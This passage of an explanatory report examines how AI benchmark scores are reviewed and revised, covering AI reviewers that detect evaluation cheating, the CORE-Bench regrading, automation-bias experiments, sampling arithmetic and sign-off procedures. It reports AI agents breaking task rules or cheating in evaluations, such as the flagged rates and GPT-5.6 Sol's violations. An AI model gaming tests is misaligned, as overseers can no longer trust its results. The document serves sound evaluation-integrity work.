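| SWE-bench Verified, second type | 0.2% | 82% |
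| Cybench (security puzzles) | 0.3% | 74% |
| CVE-Bench (attacks on known software flaws), internal version | 4.8% | Less than 1% |

Spot checks are a poor way to find rare faults. If a fault occurs in 0.3% of transcripts, a reviewer would have to read about 1,000 of them for a 95% chance of seeing at least one case.

Hamin and Edelman call their rates lower bounds, since the AI reviewers may have missed some cases. But false alarms would inflate the rates. Confidence scores of 8, 6 and 1 average 5, so a case could count even if one of the three reviewers saw almost nothing wrong.

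METR's reviewers rule on individual runs, whereas CAISI's staff checked the review procedure. According to CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating*, the team deliberately began with AI reviewers that flagged too much, read what they flagged and used the mistakes to improve the rubric. It also stored the human labels to test later versions of the system against them. The team learned that the AI reviewers were much less likely to flag legitimate solutions once they could see the benchmark's own solutions. But CAISI doesn't say that a person confirmed each case behind the published rates.

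### The regrading of CORE-Bench

CORE-Bench tests whether an AI agent can reproduce a scientific paper's results from its code and data. It is part of the Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL), run by researchers at Princeton. In late 2025, Nicholas Carlini told the HAL team that Claude Opus 4.5 did far better with Claude Code, Anthropic's own harness, than with HAL's. The automatic grader gave it 78% with Claude Code and 42% with HAL's harness. Carlini also pointed out mistakes in the grading. After a manual review, the score rose to 95%, as the team reported in *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)*.

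The team described three faults:

- The grader accepted any number within a range based on three manual runs. When all three gave exactly the same number, the range had no width, and the grader rejected answers that differed only by rounding.
- Some questions were ambiguous, and the grader rejected valid interpretations.
- One task had become impossible because a dataset was no longer online.

The team graded Opus 4.5's answers to eight tasks as correct and removed the impossible one. These faults had been hard to notice when the best agents scored about 20%, because few agents got far enough for them to matter.

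The published numbers don't quite add up. The scores on the leaderboard fit a test of 45 tasks, so 77.8% means 35 passes. Eight more passes would make 43 out of the remaining 44 tasks, or 97.7%, but the team reports two failures, which makes it 42 out of 44, or 95.5%. Perhaps one of the eight answers had already passed, or the grader had passed the impossible task. A list of the old and new grades for the nine tasks would settle the question.

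The HAL leaderboard, *CORE-Bench Hard*, shows Opus 4.5's automatic score of 77.78% beside its manual score of 95.5%, so the revision wasn't silent. But only Opus 4.5, the top entry, has a manual score. Its lead over second-place Claude Sonnet 4.5, which has an automatic score of 62.22%, is 33 points with the manual score but 16 with the automatic one. The same faults may have lowered other models' scores too.

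The team says that automatic grading worked for up to 80% of the benchmark and that people had to validate the rest. A review limited to failures can raise a score but not lower it, because it misses passes that should have failed. METR (2026) had four maintainers of open-source projects review 296 AI-written patches for SWE-bench Verified, and found that many that passed the automatic tests were not good enough to merge. The maintainers also judged code quality, which the tests don't measure, so a rejection doesn't always mean that the grader made a mistake.

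### How often people accept wrong suggestions

In the experiment closest to score review, *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) showed 2,784 online workers tables from company reports, each with a greenhouse gas emissions figure that an AI had supposedly extracted. The workers had to say whether the figure was right. The researchers had written the figures themselves, so they knew where the errors were.

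Participants caught 82% of spelling errors, such as a confused digit, and about 77% of figures taken from the wrong year or category. They caught only 31% of errors that required an understanding of the rules for what counts as a valid figure. A person who checks a benchmark's grades does much the same work, comparing a suggested value with a source and a set of rules. But these participants weren't specialists, and nobody did the task without the AI's suggestions, so the 31% may reflect the difficulty of the rules more than trust in the AI. Also, more than half of the scored figures were wrong, and reviewers who see an error only once in 20 items may be less alert.

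*Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues that shows the effect of a wrong suggestion more clearly. Twenty-seven radiologists sorted mammograms into standard categories after seeing what they believed was an AI's choice. The first ten suggestions were correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
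|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Choosing a category on a fixed scale resembles grading with a rubric, and these reviewers were trained for the task. Experience helped, though even the most experienced group got more than half of those cases wrong. But a mammogram is harder to check than a number in a table, so the error rates for simple grading are probably different.

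Training in the use of AI doesn't remove the problem either. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a trial in which some doctors received AI advice with errors and others received advice without errors. All of them could ignore the advice. According to the newsletter AI-Rx, the doctors who received faulty advice scored 14 percentage points lower than the others, who scored 84.9%. Diagnosis is an open-ended task, so this trial resembles score review less than the other two do.

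AI suggestions can also distort a benchmark when no single answer is correct. Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, asked 410 people to label the themes in excerpts from community conversations. Five people labelled each excerpt, and a label counted if at least three of them chose it. Groups without suggestions chose 40% of the labels that GPT-4 would have suggested. Groups that saw GPT-4's suggestions chose 81–87% of them, depending on how they were shown. Telling people that the suggestions came from an AI made little difference.

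Schroeder and colleagues then scored GPT-4 against both sets of human labels. Its F1 score, a measure from 0 to 1 that falls with both missed and unnecessary labels, was 0.47 against the labels people had chosen unaided and 0.79 against the ones they had chosen after seeing its suggestions. The model's answers were the same both times. This is very close to what happens when a model proposes corrections to a subjective benchmark and people approve them. The rise shows that people's agreement was no longer independent evidence, though it doesn't prove they were wrong to agree, because the task is subjective.

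### Judging first, giving reasons and adding a reviewer

Reviewers can write down their own grade before they see the suggested one. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) summarises earlier research in which this reduced over-reliance. Blind checks of AI scanners go further by hiding the scanner's verdict altogether. Dubois and colleagues add that raters ideally shouldn't know what result the researcher expects.

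A recent trial found no such benefit, but it measured something slightly different. In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues had 70 doctors diagnose written cases. Doctors who used only conventional resources scored 75%, those who answered before seeing the AI's answer scored 82%, and those who saw the AI's answer first scored 85%. The difference between 82% and 85% could easily be due to chance, and the trial was large enough to detect only a difference of about ten points. The AI alone scored about 90%, so doctors usually gained by following it. The trial doesn't show which order better protects people from an AI's mistakes.

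The study also found that when the AI saw the doctor's answer before giving its own, its list included all three of the doctor's initial diagnoses in 48% of the sampled cases, compared with 3% when it answered first. A judge model that has seen a reviewer's grade is therefore a poor source of a second opinion. The reviewer and the judge should both commit to a grade before either sees the other's.

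Reasons help less reliably. *Is That Clear?* (2026) summarises research which found that an AI's explanations can make people accept more of its advice, whether the advice is right or wrong. According to *Trusting the Tool*, though, explanations reduce over-reliance when checking the AI's output is easy compared with doing the task alone. CAISI's message numbers may therefore be more useful than its models' written justifications, because they let a person go straight to the evidence.

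Asking reviewers for a reason only when they reject a result can lead them to approve more errors. Beck and colleagues required half of their participants to supply the right figure whenever they rejected one. Those participants rejected fewer figures, both wrong and correct, so they let more errors through but were no less accurate overall. Beck and colleagues suggest having one group judge the figures and another correct those the first group rejects. An evaluation team could also require a short reason for every decision, so that approving takes as much effort as rejecting.

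A second reviewer is most useful for slips. If two people each catch 82% of spelling errors and miss them independently, together they catch 1 − 0.18² ≈ 97%. For errors that require knowledge of the rules, which each person catches 31% of the time, the same calculation gives only 1 − 0.69² ≈ 52%. Even 52% is optimistic, because two people who misunderstand the same rule will miss the same errors. Extra reviewers also help little when they all start from the same suggestion, as the five-person groups that saw GPT-4's suggestions show.

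In the emissions experiment, people with a favourable view of AI missed more errors than sceptics did. Offering a bonus made no clear difference, but it was small and went only to the top 10%. Beck and colleagues point out that AI researchers tend to view AI favourably, so they may miss errors when they review automated systems.

### Fifteen errors among 300 changes

Suppose an AI model changes 300 labels in a benchmark and 15 of the changes are wrong. A reviewer checks 30 of the changes, chosen at random. To find the chance that the reviewer sees none of the errors, take the wrong changes one at a time. The first is outside the sample with probability 270/300, because the reviewer leaves 270 of the 300 unchecked. If it is outside, the second is too with probability 269/299, and so on:

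(270/300) × (269/299) × … × (256/286) ≈ 0.20.

Even a reviewer who judges every checked change correctly therefore has about a one in five chance of missing every error. The reviewer would have to check 54 changes to reduce that chance to less than 5%.

Real reviewers also miss errors in the changes they check. If the 15 wrong changes were of the kind that Beck's participants caught only 31% of the time, a reviewer checking a sample of 30 would find none of them about 62% of the time. In that case, finding a reviewer who knows the rules would be better than adding more checks.

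Finding no errors in a sample of changes is weak evidence that all the changes are correct. If 27 of 300 changes were wrong, a random sample of 30 would still have a 5% chance of including none of them. An honest reviewer would therefore write "no errors in 30 random checks" rather than "changes verified".

A reviewer who finds errors in the sample can't just correct those and approve the rest. A sample of 30 contains 1.5 of the 15 errors on average, so about 13 or 14 would stay in the benchmark. The team has to decide in advance how many errors in the sample will lead it to reject the whole batch or check every change.

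The team can also choose some of the changes to check. If only 40 of the 300 changes could alter the models' ranking, a reviewer can read all 40 and a random sample of the other 260. The random sample is still necessary because the team may be wrong about which changes could affect the ranking.

### What a sign-off has to identify

A sign-off is a named person's recorded approval of a specific result. A useful sign-off identifies the exact version of each part that the score depends on, and a change to any part voids the sign-off. "Approved by the evaluation lead" is not specific enough, because somebody can change those parts later.

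| Part | A change that makes the sign-off void |
|---|---|
| Items and reference answers | The owner removes five unclear questions |
| Transcripts | Someone reruns a task that crashed |
| Judge or other grader | The provider withdraws the judge and the team picks a successor |
| Prompts and rubric | Someone rewords the definition of a pass |
| Code and settings | A programmer repairs the formula that combines the grades |
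| Rule for suspect runs | The team discards them instead of counting them as failures |
| Results | Someone edits a score in the published table |

The approver saw only one combination of these parts, and changing one part alone can change the score. For example, METR's faulty penalty affected published horizons even though the transcripts and grades were correct, so approving the transcripts and grades would not have protected against the error.

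Changing one part of an evaluation can also affect how another part performs. When CAISI clarified the rules in its instructions to the tested models, its AI reviewers raised fewer false alarms. The same can happen when a new judge receives an old prompt.

Software can enforce the rule. The sign-off lists a hash of each part, and the program that publishes the results compares those hashes with the current files. If any hash differs, the program labels the score "not approved" until somebody signs off again. This serves the same purpose as Part 11's link between a signature and its record.

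A void sign-off only means that nobody has approved the current version, so the team doesn't have to repeat the entire review after every edit. If a programmer has changed a comment in the code, the team can recompute the scores, confirm that every item grade is the same and sign again within minutes. It needs to compare the item grades, not just the total, because opposite changes can cancel out.

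A hosted judge is harder to cover because the team has no file to hash. The sign-off can instead include an expiry date, after which the team reruns the judge on its anchor set. Only the permission to use the judge for new scores expires. The expiry doesn't affect published scores, because the judge has already given those verdicts.

### Every change or the procedure?

Some teams have a person approve every change, while others approve a procedure, let software apply it and check a sample. METR's reviewers check flagged runs one by one, and Epoch promised a thorough human review after its AI-assisted search flagged a third of FrontierMath. CAISI suggests having people find and discard the affected runs when rule-breaking is rare, and using an extra AI judge to check every run and automatically mark violations as failures when it is common.

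A drawback of CAISI's suggestion is that it excludes a violation from the score in one case and counts it as a failure in the other. GPT-5.6 Sol's result was 71 hours with violations excluded and 11.3 hours with them counted as failures. A benchmark's owner would do better to use one treatment throughout, whether a person or an automated system does the checking.

Reviewing every change makes the most sense when a few decisions can move the headline result. In the CORE-Bench regrading, each of the nine tasks was worth about two percentage points, and nine is too few to sample. Reviewers can also notice a fault that nobody anticipated, such as a range whose endpoints are equal, whereas an approved procedure would repeat it on every model.

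Reviewing all 300 changes in the example would take 50 hours at ten minutes each, compared with nine hours for a sample of 54, and the faulty scores would stay up in the meantime. A large queue can also make the review worse. Someone who has approved 200 correct changes in a row has little reason to expect an error in the next one and may miss it, as the radiologists' results show can happen after a run of good suggestions.

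People who review changes one at a time can also favour a model if they know which one gains. They have less room to do this if the team sets a procedure before seeing any scores and applies it to every model. If HAL had regraded all its stored CORE-Bench runs under the corrected rules, readers could have compared the 95.5% directly with the other entries.

A team can sensibly approve the procedure for routine changes and have people check a random sample of them, but require individual approval for any change that alters a ranking, moves a result across a pass mark or doesn't fit the rules. The sample has to be large enough for the error rate the team will accept, and someone outside the team can draw it. Dubois and colleagues list the right sample size for validating AI scanners as an open question, though they settled on 25% of the data in their own example.

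Neither approach works if the approver depends on the people who gain from the result. Carlini works at Anthropic, which makes Opus 4.5, so the CORE-Bench score would have been much less convincing if HAL's own team had not spent three days validating the findings. METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol was less independent in one respect, because OpenAI's communications and legal team had to review and approve the post before publication. METR says the review did not change its conclusions and that both sides understood the purpose to be protecting confidential information. But OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions that relied on non-public information, and METR warns readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

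METR disclosed this arrangement, so readers can take it into account. They also need to know how often an approver rejects a revision. If the reviewer of the 300 label changes publishes how many were rejected as well as how many were approved, zero rejections would give outsiders a reason to check the work, and in this case they would find 15 errors.
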